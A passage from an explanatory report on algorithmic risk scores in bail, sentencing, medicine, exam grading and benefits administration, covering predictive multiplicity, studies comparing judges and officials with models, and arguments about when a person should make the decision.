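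Releasing the same defendant repeatedly would improve a court's estimate of his risk very slowly. The researchers simulated someone with a 20% risk and found that a court would have to release him about 100 times to narrow its estimate to a range of ten percentage points.

The study assumes that a person's own tendency stays the same over the years unless their recorded features change. It also had little data on each of the many defendants who appeared only once. The "own risk" it estimates is still a group rate, but the group consists of one person's court dates instead of other people's. Lum and colleagues recommend telling judges and the officials who choose such tools that confidence in any one person's risk group is usually low.

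### One hundred patients and 59,400 models

A hospital normally sees a single model, so it can't tell how different a patient's estimated risk would be if the developer had made other reasonable choices. Barreñada and colleagues measured this difference for a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors in this field commonly use a risk of 10% as the threshold for action.

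The researchers set aside 100 real patients from a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. They combined 33 ways to build the model, such as different types of regression and methods that combine decision trees, with six ways of defining the measurements or filling in missing ones, and with training data that reflected patients in Leuven, Rome or Malmö. For each of the 594 combinations, they trained one model on each of 100 random samples of patients. They then ran all 59,400 models on the same 100 people.

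They did this with training samples of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 cases. To get samples that large, they generated synthetic patients from the real records, and they repeated the analysis at the smallest size with real patients. In the table, the 95% range is the spread of one patient's risk estimates after dropping the highest and lowest 2.5%.

| | Average 95% range for one patient, 10,000 training cases | Models that disagree with the majority decision, 400 cases | Models that disagree with the majority decision, 10,000 cases |
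|---|---|---|---|
| One recipe, different random samples | 4 percentage points | 6% | 1% |
| All 594 recipes | 39 percentage points | 12% | 11% |

Collecting more data nearly eliminated the differences between models built the same way, but barely reduced the differences between models built in different ways. For one patient, the estimates differed by as much as 99 points, almost the whole scale. Yet the average AUC was between 0.92 and 0.93 throughout, so a buyer who looked only at that figure would have seen no sign of these differences.

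The 11% is an average over patients. The figure is close to zero for a patient on whom nearly every model agrees, and it can be as high as 50% for someone whose referral depends entirely on which model the hospital bought.

Some of the spread comes from training on patients in Rome or Malmö and testing in Leuven. A hospital can reduce that part by using its own records. Malignant tumours were also common in this dataset, at 37%, and risks spread out less when the outcome is rare. On the other hand, the researchers used the same six features in every model, such as the patient's age and the size of the tumour. They think they underestimated the uncertainty on balance.

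They nevertheless argue that treating patients according to a model is justified if it gives better results overall, even when an equally useful model would treat some patients differently. Suppose two models each find 90 of 100 cancers but miss different ones. A hospital can reasonably pick either, but for up to 20 patients the choice determines whether their cancer is found. Barreñada and colleagues therefore want predictions to inform a conversation between doctor and patient, not determine the treatment.

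### Equally accurate models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity can arise even when developers make all the same choices. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 neural networks to classify medical images, 50 for each combination of image type and network design. The 50 models in each group differed only in the random starting values of their last layer.

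With two exceptions, statistical tests could not distinguish the accuracy of the models within each set of 50, but the models gave different answers about some patients. At least one of the 50 models disagreed with the others on 1.2% of images in the most consistent set, which classified blood cells, and on 50% of images in the least consistent set, which classified breast ultrasounds.

This test is strict, because a case counts as unstable if even one model gives a different result. Some of the models described as "equally valid" may also have been worse than others. In one of the ultrasound sets, accuracy varied by as much as 16%, and even a gap that large may not be statistically significant when the test set is small. But picking the best model was difficult, because models that did well on the data used to choose among them often did poorly on the final test.

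A larger network raised accuracy on breast ultrasounds from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by almost 13 percentage points. On X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and overall agreement barely changed, but about 5% of the images switched between stable and unstable. A hospital that made that upgrade would have seen the same accuracy figure, even though the set of patients who received arbitrary answers had changed.

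In violence assessment, the evaluator's choice of tool might have a similar effect to the random numbers. Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, find little evidence that any one validated tool predicts violence better than another. (They still consider such group-based tools useful for assessing individuals.)

Multiplicity can also be fairly mild. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They built new models from about 17,500 releases and collected 78 that were similarly accurate and had similarly small gaps in error rates between groups. The models gave quite different weights to the same features. Even so, two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of the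 people released in 2019, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of them. Most of the differing predictions were for people close to the threshold.

The models in Catalonia could have agreed much less often. If 78 models are each wrong about 30% of people, and the errors are spread as evenly as possible, two models will agree about only 57% of people on average. Agreement in Catalonia was higher because the models mostly made the same mistakes. This makes it less reassuring, since a stable score doesn't help a prisoner whom all 78 models wrongly rate as dangerous.

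The researchers suggest that the models were similar because they had to meet demanding requirements. For instance, each had to treat groups roughly evenly, and none could rate a prisoner as lower risk because of a worse record. The 78 models also came from one simple family and used the same records. The ovarian models varied much more widely, so the two results are compatible, and neither gives a typical figure that a buyer could apply to another system.

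Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner in a disputed case the lowest score that any of the models produces. In their test, this wrongly flagged 28% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for an ordinary model. It also missed 31% of the people who did reoffend, compared with 17% for the ordinary model. They defend this trade-off with the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, and they limit the rule to punitive decisions. The same rule would be dangerous in a cancer clinic, where a low score can mean that a patient gets no treatment.

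### When a school's past fixed a pupil's grade

England's exam grades in 2020 show what can happen when an organisation treats a group rate as a fact about a person. Exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, so teachers ranked their pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used a statistical model to work out how many of each grade a school should receive, based mainly on the school's results in the previous three years and adjusted for the 2020 pupils' results in earlier exams. Pupils received those grades in the order their teachers had ranked them.

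If nobody at a school with 20 physics pupils had earned the top grade in three years, and this year's group had similar earlier results, the model would probably award no top grades. The best physicist the school had ever taught would rank first and receive the second-highest grade. Her work could not raise that grade because it affected only her rank.

Very small classes had too little past data for the model, so their pupils received the grades their teachers had proposed, which were generally higher than the model's. Such classes were more common in private schools.

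Ofqual had tested the model on exams from 2019. The model gave many pupils a different grade from the one they had earned, though it was usually no more than one grade out. The test was favourable to the model because it ranked pupils by their real exam marks instead of a teacher's judgement. Exams are imprecise too, since two examiners do not always give the same essay the same grade, but an examiner's mistake is at least about something the pupil wrote.

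The national results looked plausible, which had been one of the model's main purposes, but many individual pupils received lower grades than their teachers had proposed. This happened with nearly 40% of A-level grades, which decide university places. The government abandoned the calculated grades within days and let pupils have their teachers' grades where these were higher.

### What to demand before a score affects someone

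An organisation should ask the developer to show how a person's score changes across models the developer would be willing to defend. The models should differ in their random starting numbers, training records, type of model and treatment of missing data. The developer can run each model on the same few hundred real cases and report, for each case, the range of scores and the share of models that put the person on the other side of the threshold. The organisation should agree the list of variations in advance, because the developer could otherwise get a stable result by choosing 50 almost identical models.

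*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends that medical models produce at least a margin of error that reflects only the number of training cases. One tool for head injuries already does this. It gives a hypothetical 54-year-old patient a 59% risk of death or severe disability, with a range of 48% to 69%, and a doctor would regard the risk as high anywhere in that range. If the range were 8% to 89%, the doctor might do better to ignore the score. But such a range can leave out much of the uncertainty. In the ovarian study, the spread was 4 points when only the sample varied and 39 when the way the model was built varied too.

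When defensible models disagree about a person, the system should withhold its score and refer the case to a human reviewer. Lockfisch and colleagues found that combining several models, and abstaining when too few agreed, made the remaining predictions more accurate and stable. How much agreement to require depends partly on staff time. A hospital that required all 50 models to agree would have had to send half of the breast ultrasounds in the least stable set to a doctor. Barreñada and colleagues suggest a simpler minimum, that each prediction should rest on the equivalent of at least ten patients. Neither rule catches the cases that every model gets wrong, so agreement between models should not exempt a case from other checks.

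Calling Daniel "high risk" presents a group rate as a trait of his. A fairer report would state that 40 of 100 past defendants with the same three recorded features missed court and 60 attended. It would also include the range of estimates from other defensible models and note that the court has no record of why he missed his earlier date.

The patients Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. One member of a group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a cancer that mostly affects young people, recalled a consultant's "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable the figure had been. A range instead of a single figure might have changed the choice of treatment. The same person accepted that some families would rather not know, especially when only one treatment is available.

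A lender has less reason to withhold details. It can tell an applicant which of her recorded features it used, that 15% of past borrowers with those features defaulted, and that its limit is 12%, rather than telling her that she is likely to default. She can then check whether her record is correct and whether it omits something important.

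## Comparing the model with the people it would replace

A model may make better decisions than the officials who decide now despite serious faults, or worse ones despite being accurate. An organisation therefore has to compare three arrangements: the person alone, the model alone, and the person with the model's advice. A good result for one doesn't mean another will do well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, points out that a tool can predict well without outperforming judges, and can outperform them without improving their decisions when they use it as advice.

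Suppose a benefits office has enough staff to investigate 100 of every 1,000 claims.

| Who chooses the 100 claims | Ineligible claims found |
|---|---|
| Official alone | 30 |
| Model alone | 40 |
| Official who sees the model's scores | 36 |

With the scores, the official finds 36 ineligible claims instead of 30, but using the model's list unchanged would have found 40. If the law requires a person to choose, the office should compare 36 with 30 and adopt the scores. If the law allows the office to use the model's list unchanged, it should compare 36 with 40 and ask whether the official's changes achieve enough to justify missing four ineligible claims.

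Each row covers the same claims, the same number of investigations and the same outcome. The comparison would otherwise be unfair, because an official who investigated 200 claims would probably find more ineligible ones than a model limited to 100, even if she chose badly.

### Why formulas usually predict better

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with formulas for more than seventy years. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the two on predictions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In nearly all of them, a simple formula predicted at least as well as the professionals.

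Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, the professional was clearly better in 6% to 16%, and the two were about equal in the rest. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, cite a later analysis of 41 studies that also favoured formulas, including for predicting violence and other crime.

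Judges can be inconsistent. If two judges make opposite predictions from the same file, one of them must be wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases in which judges' decisions differed enormously even though cases were assigned at random. The economist Mullainathan adds that the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. People also use less of the file than they think. Judges say they weigh many factors when they set bail, but in one experiment a two-factor rule best described the decisions of three-quarters of the participants.

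*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known estimate of how much a model could improve on judges' decisions. The researchers trained a model on bail records and simulated a court that followed it. The simulated court could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, but violent crime fell too. The simulated court could also reduce racial disparities.

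Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with selective labels by comparing lenient and strict judges, who received cases at random. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what the judges had seen. They chose to study bail decisions because the law let these judges consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. In sentencing, a judge may jail a low-risk person as punishment, and a comparison based on risk would wrongly count that as a bad prediction.

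According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next-riskiest defendants. A second model, trained to imitate the judges, also did better than they did. It presumably copied their good and bad habits but applied them the same way every time, so inconsistency alone seems to explain part of the judges' worse performance.

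These gains are simulated, and they assume that the court follows the model in every case. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted, and found that at least 20% of them made systematic prediction mistakes. Letting a model decide only the cases where they made these mistakes was clearly an improvement. Whether it should decide all the cases depended on how one weighs jailing people against misconduct.

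### Broken legs, and aims that a score leaves out

Meehl also gave the classic argument for keeping a person involved. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the records.

People see too many exceptions to a formula's predictions. Suppose a formula is right about 800 of 1,000 people, and 20 of its mistakes involve a rare decisive fact. An official finds 15 of these and corrects them. She also overrides the formula in 60 other cases because of details that seem important but aren't. If the formula was right about 48 of those, she has introduced 48 errors and removed 12. The number of correct predictions falls from 800 to 779. When both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding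 yes-or-no predictions helps only if more than half of the overrides are right.

In some jobs, people have far more useful information that isn't in the record. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate, from a study of Georgia State University's advising programme, that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm did not have. An adviser who talks to students may hear about a sick parent or a lost job, for example.

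People may also reduce the disparity a model would produce between groups. Call workers at the Allegheny County child-abuse hotline see a screening tool's score before they decide whether a case goes forward. In a study summarised by Lee and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward was 9% under the workers and would have been 20% under the tool alone.

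A narrower gap could mean that the workers took into account that Black families are reported more readily, or that they left some children in danger. The figures on the gap don't show which, though Lee and colleagues mention another hotline study in which workers followed wrong scores less often than correct ones.

In other cases, the person making the decision has aims other than the one the model was built for. In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, largely to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The tool did not produce the gains in public safety that its designers had expected.

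A judge may be lenient towards a 19-year-old because she thinks he deserves less blame than a man of 40. That leniency is a mistake if one counts only reoffending, but measures of accuracy cannot show whether she is right about blame. Other departures from the tool's advice are harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac also found that Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences when judges departed from it.

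Their simulation suggests that judges who always followed the tool would have imposed fewer and shorter prison terms, with slightly more reoffending. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

### Which judges beat the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured what judges achieve by overriding algorithmic recommendations in the bail court of a large city on the American east coast. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, and they overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations.

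A judge may override a score because she wants to detain more people in general, which is a policy preference unrelated to her skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest scores would have missed court or been rearrested. Some of those people were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. They used the near-random assignment of cases, plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges, and extended the line to an imaginary judge who released everyone.

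On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Of all the judges, 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. This figure is much less certain than the 90%, with a margin of error from about 41% to 97%.

The paper also reports that releasing everyone would reduce the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to an estimated 14.7%. The number of cases would still rise, because more people would be released. The judges released 83% of defendants, so every 1,000 defendants produced about 132 cases of misconduct. Releasing all 1,000 would produce about 147. Many people would think it worthwhile to accept 15 more cases of misconduct to keep 170 people out of jail.

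The better and worse judges used the recorded features in much the same way, but differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. The worse judges gave too much weight to an address in another state, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors that court staff had noted, which predict a great deal. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, the worse judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, and the better judges on mental health, substance abuse and money.

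Judges in this court had unusually little information. They generally decided from the report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The results therefore provide little evidence about an official who interviews a claimant for half an hour.

A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the model would have trouble reliably identifying them. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well, but Angelova and colleagues found most individual estimates too imprecise to tell who was good, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. Years of experience did not help identify the better judges. Police work was the only background that mattered, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

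### What a mistake costs the person who decides

A judge may end up in the newspapers if she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, whereas nobody will ever know that she detained someone harmless. A recommendation can change how she weighs these risks even when it contains no new information, because she can cite it afterwards.

Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested how recommendations affected bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received them in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that mistakes had less serious consequences for judges when they had such a recommendation. Lee and colleagues report that judges overrode the recommended default to set harsher bail terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

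Pressure from voters can make judges follow a model's advice more often. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, but an organisation that measures success by how often staff follow the model would have recorded an improvement.

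### A randomised trial with no clear effect

Most of these studies have to estimate what would have happened without the score, or without the judge. A randomised trial avoids much of that. Imai and colleagues (2023) ran the first such trial on real court decisions, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points score based on nine factors. They randomised whether the court saw the score in 1,891 cases.

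Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 70% of the time when the score was available. The rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly between cases with the score and cases without it. As with the Durham police tool, frequent agreement doesn't show how much the score influenced decisions.

The trial's results make a large effect unlikely, but a small one is still possible. If half the cases had the score and about 30% ended in the outcome of interest, the margin of error would be roughly four percentage points. The trial could easily have missed a difference of 2.4 points, which was the effect of overrides in the bail study. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes the trial as an experiment with a single judge, so another judge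 might have responded quite differently.

Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used the same trial to compare the PSA alone with human decisions alone, and the PSA performed worse. It had a higher false positive rate for reoffending, so it would have imposed cash bail on more people unnecessarily. This need not conflict with the two large bail studies, because different scores can perform differently. The east-coast city had built and tested its tool on its own defendants, whereas many American courts share the PSA. The studies also counted different errors, with this one counting unnecessary cash bail and the other two counting missed court dates and rearrests.

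Weaker evidence is more favourable to the scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which courts jailed fewer people when they used risk tools, and reoffending was slightly lower. However, more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

### COMPAS against people on the internet

In a study published in 2018, Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked them to predict who would be arrested again within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, was right 65% of the time.

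Lin and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Each description listed only five relevant facts, participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and nearly half of the defendants were rearrested. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and varied these conditions. The table gives the share of correct predictions on the COMPAS records. The last column follows from the base rate.

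| Outcome to predict | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS | Predicting that nobody is rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | 62% | 64% | 65% | 52% |
| Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

The original result held up on the original task, but when the outcome was rare, people without feedback did far worse than COMPAS. They predicted too many arrests, even though the researchers had told them the base rate. COMPAS, however, was no more accurate than predicting that nobody would be rearrested.

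Ranking people by risk gives a more useful comparison. Lin and colleagues used records of 1,954 people on probation, 9% of whom later returned to custody. When participants saw a fuller description with ten risk factors, the half of the group they rated as riskiest contained 58% of those who returned to custody. A random half would contain 50%. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by an existing tool and 80% when ranked by a simple statistical model. People had ranked about as well as the model when given only the basic facts, but the extra information improved the model's ranking and left theirs almost unchanged.

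Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute the strong human performance in the 2018 study to feedback. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because participants without it still scored 62% on the same records. The nearly even base rate probably mattered at least as much. Feedback is still valuable where outcomes are rare, and judges seldom get it. A court could record each judge's estimate of risk and later show her what happened to the people she released.

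The participants were not judges, so professionals might do better. But the descriptions contained only relevant information, while a real judge also sees a defendant's clothes and hears the prosecutor's tone of voice, which might be distracting.

### Whether two deciders are better than one

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The losses occurred in tasks that involved a decision, while results were more promising in tasks such as writing text.

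To improve on a model's predictions, a person has to know when the model is wrong, and someone who predicts less well than the model often can't tell. In one of the court experiments that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants who saw a risk score predicted better than those who did not, but still much worse than the score itself.

The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before the language models of 2025 and 2026. The court studies are even less like current AI, since most of the tools in use are old-fashioned points scores. A language model that reads the case notes would have some of the information that now gives a good official an advantage. Officials would also find it harder to improve on its decisions, so the finding that people worsen the results of a model that outperforms them may become more relevant. This is only a guess until someone tests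 such a system on real decisions about claimants or defendants.

A model that advises people may have little effect on their decisions, which limits both the good and the harm it can do. In a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, admissions officers at a selective American university saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The researchers built two similarly accurate models and chose at random which one's score the officers saw for each application. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, but a more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission, even where the models disagreed widely.

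This protected applicants from predictive multiplicity, because their places did not depend on which model the university used. It also leaves unclear what the scores contributed. Officers may have used them to decide which applications to read first. But if scores don't affect who gets in, making them more accurate is unlikely to improve admissions much.

### Running the comparison in one's own office

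In a single trial, an office can compare officials working alone, the model alone, and officials using the model. The model scores every case, but only a randomly chosen group of officials sees the scores. The scores also show which cases the model would have chosen by itself. The office still needs to check a random sample of the cases that weren't selected.

The trial has to run long enough for habits to form. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool. Suppose officials catch five more ineligible claims per 100 when they first see the scores, but only two more after a year. A one-month pilot would overstate the lasting benefit by three claims per 100. If the system then breaks down and they catch four fewer per 100 than colleagues who never used it, using the tool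 has also reduced their skill.

A study needs fewer people if each official sees the tool's scores for some cases and not others. But Wang and Baiocchi warn that what an official learns from the scored cases will affect how she handles the rest, which biases the comparison. They propose having some officials always use the tool, some never use it, and others start or stop at random times.

Before the trial begins, the office should settle which outcomes count and how much a needless investigation matters compared with a missed case. Otherwise people can choose the measure that suits them once they have seen the results. It should also ask officials to record a reason for each override, and then check those cases separately. Finding that overrides based on a phone call to the claimant are usually right, and that those based on her address are usually wrong, would be more useful than knowing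 whether staff beat the model on average.

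## Choosing which decisions a person must make

A comparison between a model and officials gives an average over many cases. It doesn't settle who should make each decision, partly because one system often makes several kinds of decision. A benefits system may approve claims, refuse them, select some for investigation and stop payments, and each kind of mistake hurts people differently. An organisation can therefore let software make some of these decisions and require a person to make others.

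### Reasons to require a person

A wrong decision is worse when it does serious harm that nobody can undo, even if the sum of money involved is the same. If a shop wrongly refuses a customer a store card, the customer can apply elsewhere the next day. If an office wrongly stops a family's benefit for three months, it can pay the arrears, but the family may have lost its home by then.

When a wrong decision would do serious harm, that is a reason to add a second check before anything happens to the claimant. Suppose a model wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 eligible claims, and the office stops a payment only if an official who has contacted the claimant agrees. If she wrongly agrees in a tenth of those cases, five people lose their money instead of 50. The seriousness of a case doesn't mean that an official will make fewer mistakes than the model, and where the model predicts better, leaving the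 most serious cases to an official alone could increase the number of serious mistakes.

It also matters whether the person affected can go elsewhere. Wang and colleagues point out that a job applicant can usually try other employers with other criteria, whereas a single authority decides whether to detain a defendant. They ask for more justification when a decision imposes a burden, such as detention, than when it offers an opportunity, such as a university place, though they admit that the two can be hard to tell apart.

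A person can use decisive facts that are missing from the record, but only if she learns them. A university adviser, for example, may hear that a student's parent is sick. An official who reads the same form as the model, without time to phone anyone, has no facts about the case that the model lacks. Before assigning a decision to staff for this reason, an organisation should ask them which facts changed their minds in the past year and how they learned each one. If they learned most of these facts from phone calls, whoever makes the decision needs time to make calls.

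Some rules require discretion. A statute may let an office waive a penalty for "good cause" or pay early in cases of "hardship". Software can't apply these words until somebody turns them into conditions, for instance that good cause means at least two nights in hospital, which rewrites the rule. English law limits how rigid even human officials may be. In a 1970 case about government grants for gas cylinders, the House of Lords allowed a ministry to follow a fixed policy, but only if it remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An office that automates such a decision needs to give people a way to reach an official who will listen. However, discretion leaves room for prejudice, and many rules don't need it, such as those that depend only on whether a claimant has reached pension age.

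A model gives a new kind of case a score that looks like any other. Suppose a government creates a visa for refugees from a war, and the holders start to claim benefits. The model has no past cases like theirs, so it will treat them like whichever group their records most resemble. An official hasn't met such a case either, but she can notice that it is new and look up the rules. The office can program the system to refer a case to an official if it has an unfamiliar category or too few similar past cases. This won't catch a case that is new only in a way the form doesn't ask about.

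A person may also have a claim to be heard, even if the hearing is unlikely to change the result. An office that accuses a woman of fraud has power over her, and she can reasonably expect someone with the authority to drop the case to put the accusation to her and consider her answer. Answers also expose errors in the file. The claim is strong for accusations and punishments and weak for approvals, which hardly anyone wants to contest. A hearing held after the decision is too late if the decision does immediate harm.

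The public seems to care about this. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's effects, cites a survey in which 91% of British adults were concerned about computers making important decisions without human input. The figure does not show how many of them would wait an extra month for their money so that a person could decide.

### The case against predicting people's futures

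Wang and colleagues go further than these criteria and argue that one kind of system, which they call predictive optimization, is illegitimate by default. Such a system uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, and bases a decision about that individual on the prediction. A college that predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions is using predictive optimization. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score is not, and neither is one that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers.

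Wang and colleagues open with an invented American state that abolishes the minimum driving age and licenses anyone whose predicted accident risk is low enough. Accidents fall at first. But wealth and neighbourhood turn out to predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are less likely to get a licence, and some families move house to improve a score. Teenagers who are refused a licence can't find out why. Wang and colleagues think most people would reject such a scheme at once, and that real systems seem more acceptable only because people are used to them.

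The argument has five steps.

1. Developers justify these systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and the public has accepted the systems on the strength of those promises. Keeping them is therefore a minimum condition of legitimacy.
2. Seven flaws undermine the promises. Each arises from an ordinary step in building or using a model.
3. The researchers looked for the seven flaws in eight consequential systems, including COMPAS and the Allegheny County child-welfare tool, and found at least partial evidence in all 56 combinations.
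4. Technical repairs don't remove the flaws without giving up what made the system attractive. An experiment could show whether a decision helps people, for example, but it might take years and would have to be repeated elsewhere.
5. New systems will therefore probably have the same flaws, so the developer should have to prove otherwise before anyone uses the system. Critics should not have to prove harm each time.

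Four of the flaws are already familiar: a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the label may be a poor proxy, the population may differ from the training data, and people's lives are hard to predict. The other three concern groups, appeals and gaming.

The flaw about groups follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model gives everyone a score of either 20% or 60%, both perfectly calibrated, and an office flags everyone who scores 60%.

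| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored at 60% | 500 | 250 |
| People scored at 20% | 500 | 750 |
| People who will have the outcome | 400 | 300 |
| People who won't | 600 | 700 |
| Of those who won't, wrongly flagged | 200 (33%) | 100 (14%) |

In both groups, 60% of flagged people have the outcome, so a flag means the same thing in each. Yet among people without the outcome, members of group A are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as members of the other group. When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, a calibrated model can't also equalise this error, so somebody has to choose which kind of fairness to give up. Wang and colleagues criticise developers for advertising fairness without explaining which kind they chose.

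Appeals use up some of the staff time that automation was supposed to save. A person who wants to contest a prediction needs to know what data the system used and how, and somebody has to review the objection. This extra work may be why Wang and colleagues found no satisfactory appeals process in any of the eight systems. In Allegheny County, a glitch gave some families wrong risk scores, and the families could not object because they didn't know about the error.

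Ranking people by a prediction can reward them for gaming it. A rejected scheme for allocating kidneys would have ranked patients by how many years a transplant was likely to add to their lives. Younger patients would have scored better, so someone with failing kidneys would have had a better chance of a transplant if they lost them sooner, and less reason to look after them.

The evidence for the third step is weaker than the total of 56 findings suggests. The researchers marked 34 of them as resting on partial or circumstantial evidence, including all seven for Velogica, the life insurance tool. They attribute this mainly to secretive developers and a lack of research. These gaps are a fair reason to demand disclosure, but they don't show that a system has the flaw. The researchers also chose the eight systems for their importance and documentation, so the systems may not be typical.

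### Human deciders share many of the flaws

A judge who detains a man because she expects him to reoffend is also predicting his future. She never finds out what the people she detained would have done, and her experience may come from another town. His life is as hard for her to predict as it is for a model. The arithmetic that limits how equally predictions can treat different groups also applies to hers, and defendants can change how they dress and behave in court to influence her. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, and officials often predict less well than a formula. An organisation that responds to the argument by asking officials to predict the same outcome unaided will keep most of these flaws and may make more mistakes.

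Some researchers, including the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, also defend prediction for decisions like whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the rain, so a forecast is enough to decide. Their main example was hip and knee replacement. A patient who dies within a year of the operation endures a painful recovery for little benefit, so a health system might give the operation to someone else. They estimated that reassigning the operations of the riskiest 10% of American Medicare patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

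Wang and colleagues reply that almost four people would wait for each futile operation avoided. The calculation also assumes that patients with the same risk of death benefit equally from surgery, and it leaves out how much risk each of them would accept to walk without pain. They say they have found no real decision that works like the umbrella example. They acknowledge that their objection is weaker if the model identifies only the riskiest 1%.

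A model still differs from a judge. A judge's quirks affect only the people in her courtroom, while a model used across a state makes the same mistake everywhere. A defendant can ask a judge for reasons, although the ones she gives may not be her actual reasons. When officials disagree about a case, they sometimes discuss what the rule is for, which doesn't happen once a vendor has fixed what the model predicts.

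The argument therefore seems more convincing as an objection to deciding by prediction than as an objection to software. It supports replacing prediction with another approach as much as it supports replacing software with a person. A court can send reminders instead of detaining people who might forget a hearing. A university can set a minimum standard and draw lots among those who meet it, though a lottery would be a very bad way to set bail. When Covid vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave them to broad categories such as health workers and the elderly instead of ranking individuals by predicted risk of death. People could understand the categories, argue about them and work out roughly when their own turn would come.

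Wang and colleagues allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, does serious harm. They also see little wrong with a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is reasonable where a sole authority imposes serious burdens. Predictions that officials make without a model in the same cases deserve the same suspicion.

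### Five ways to divide the work

Under full automation, software approves or refuses cases without human review. This suits decisions with clear rules, reliable data and errors that are easy to reverse.

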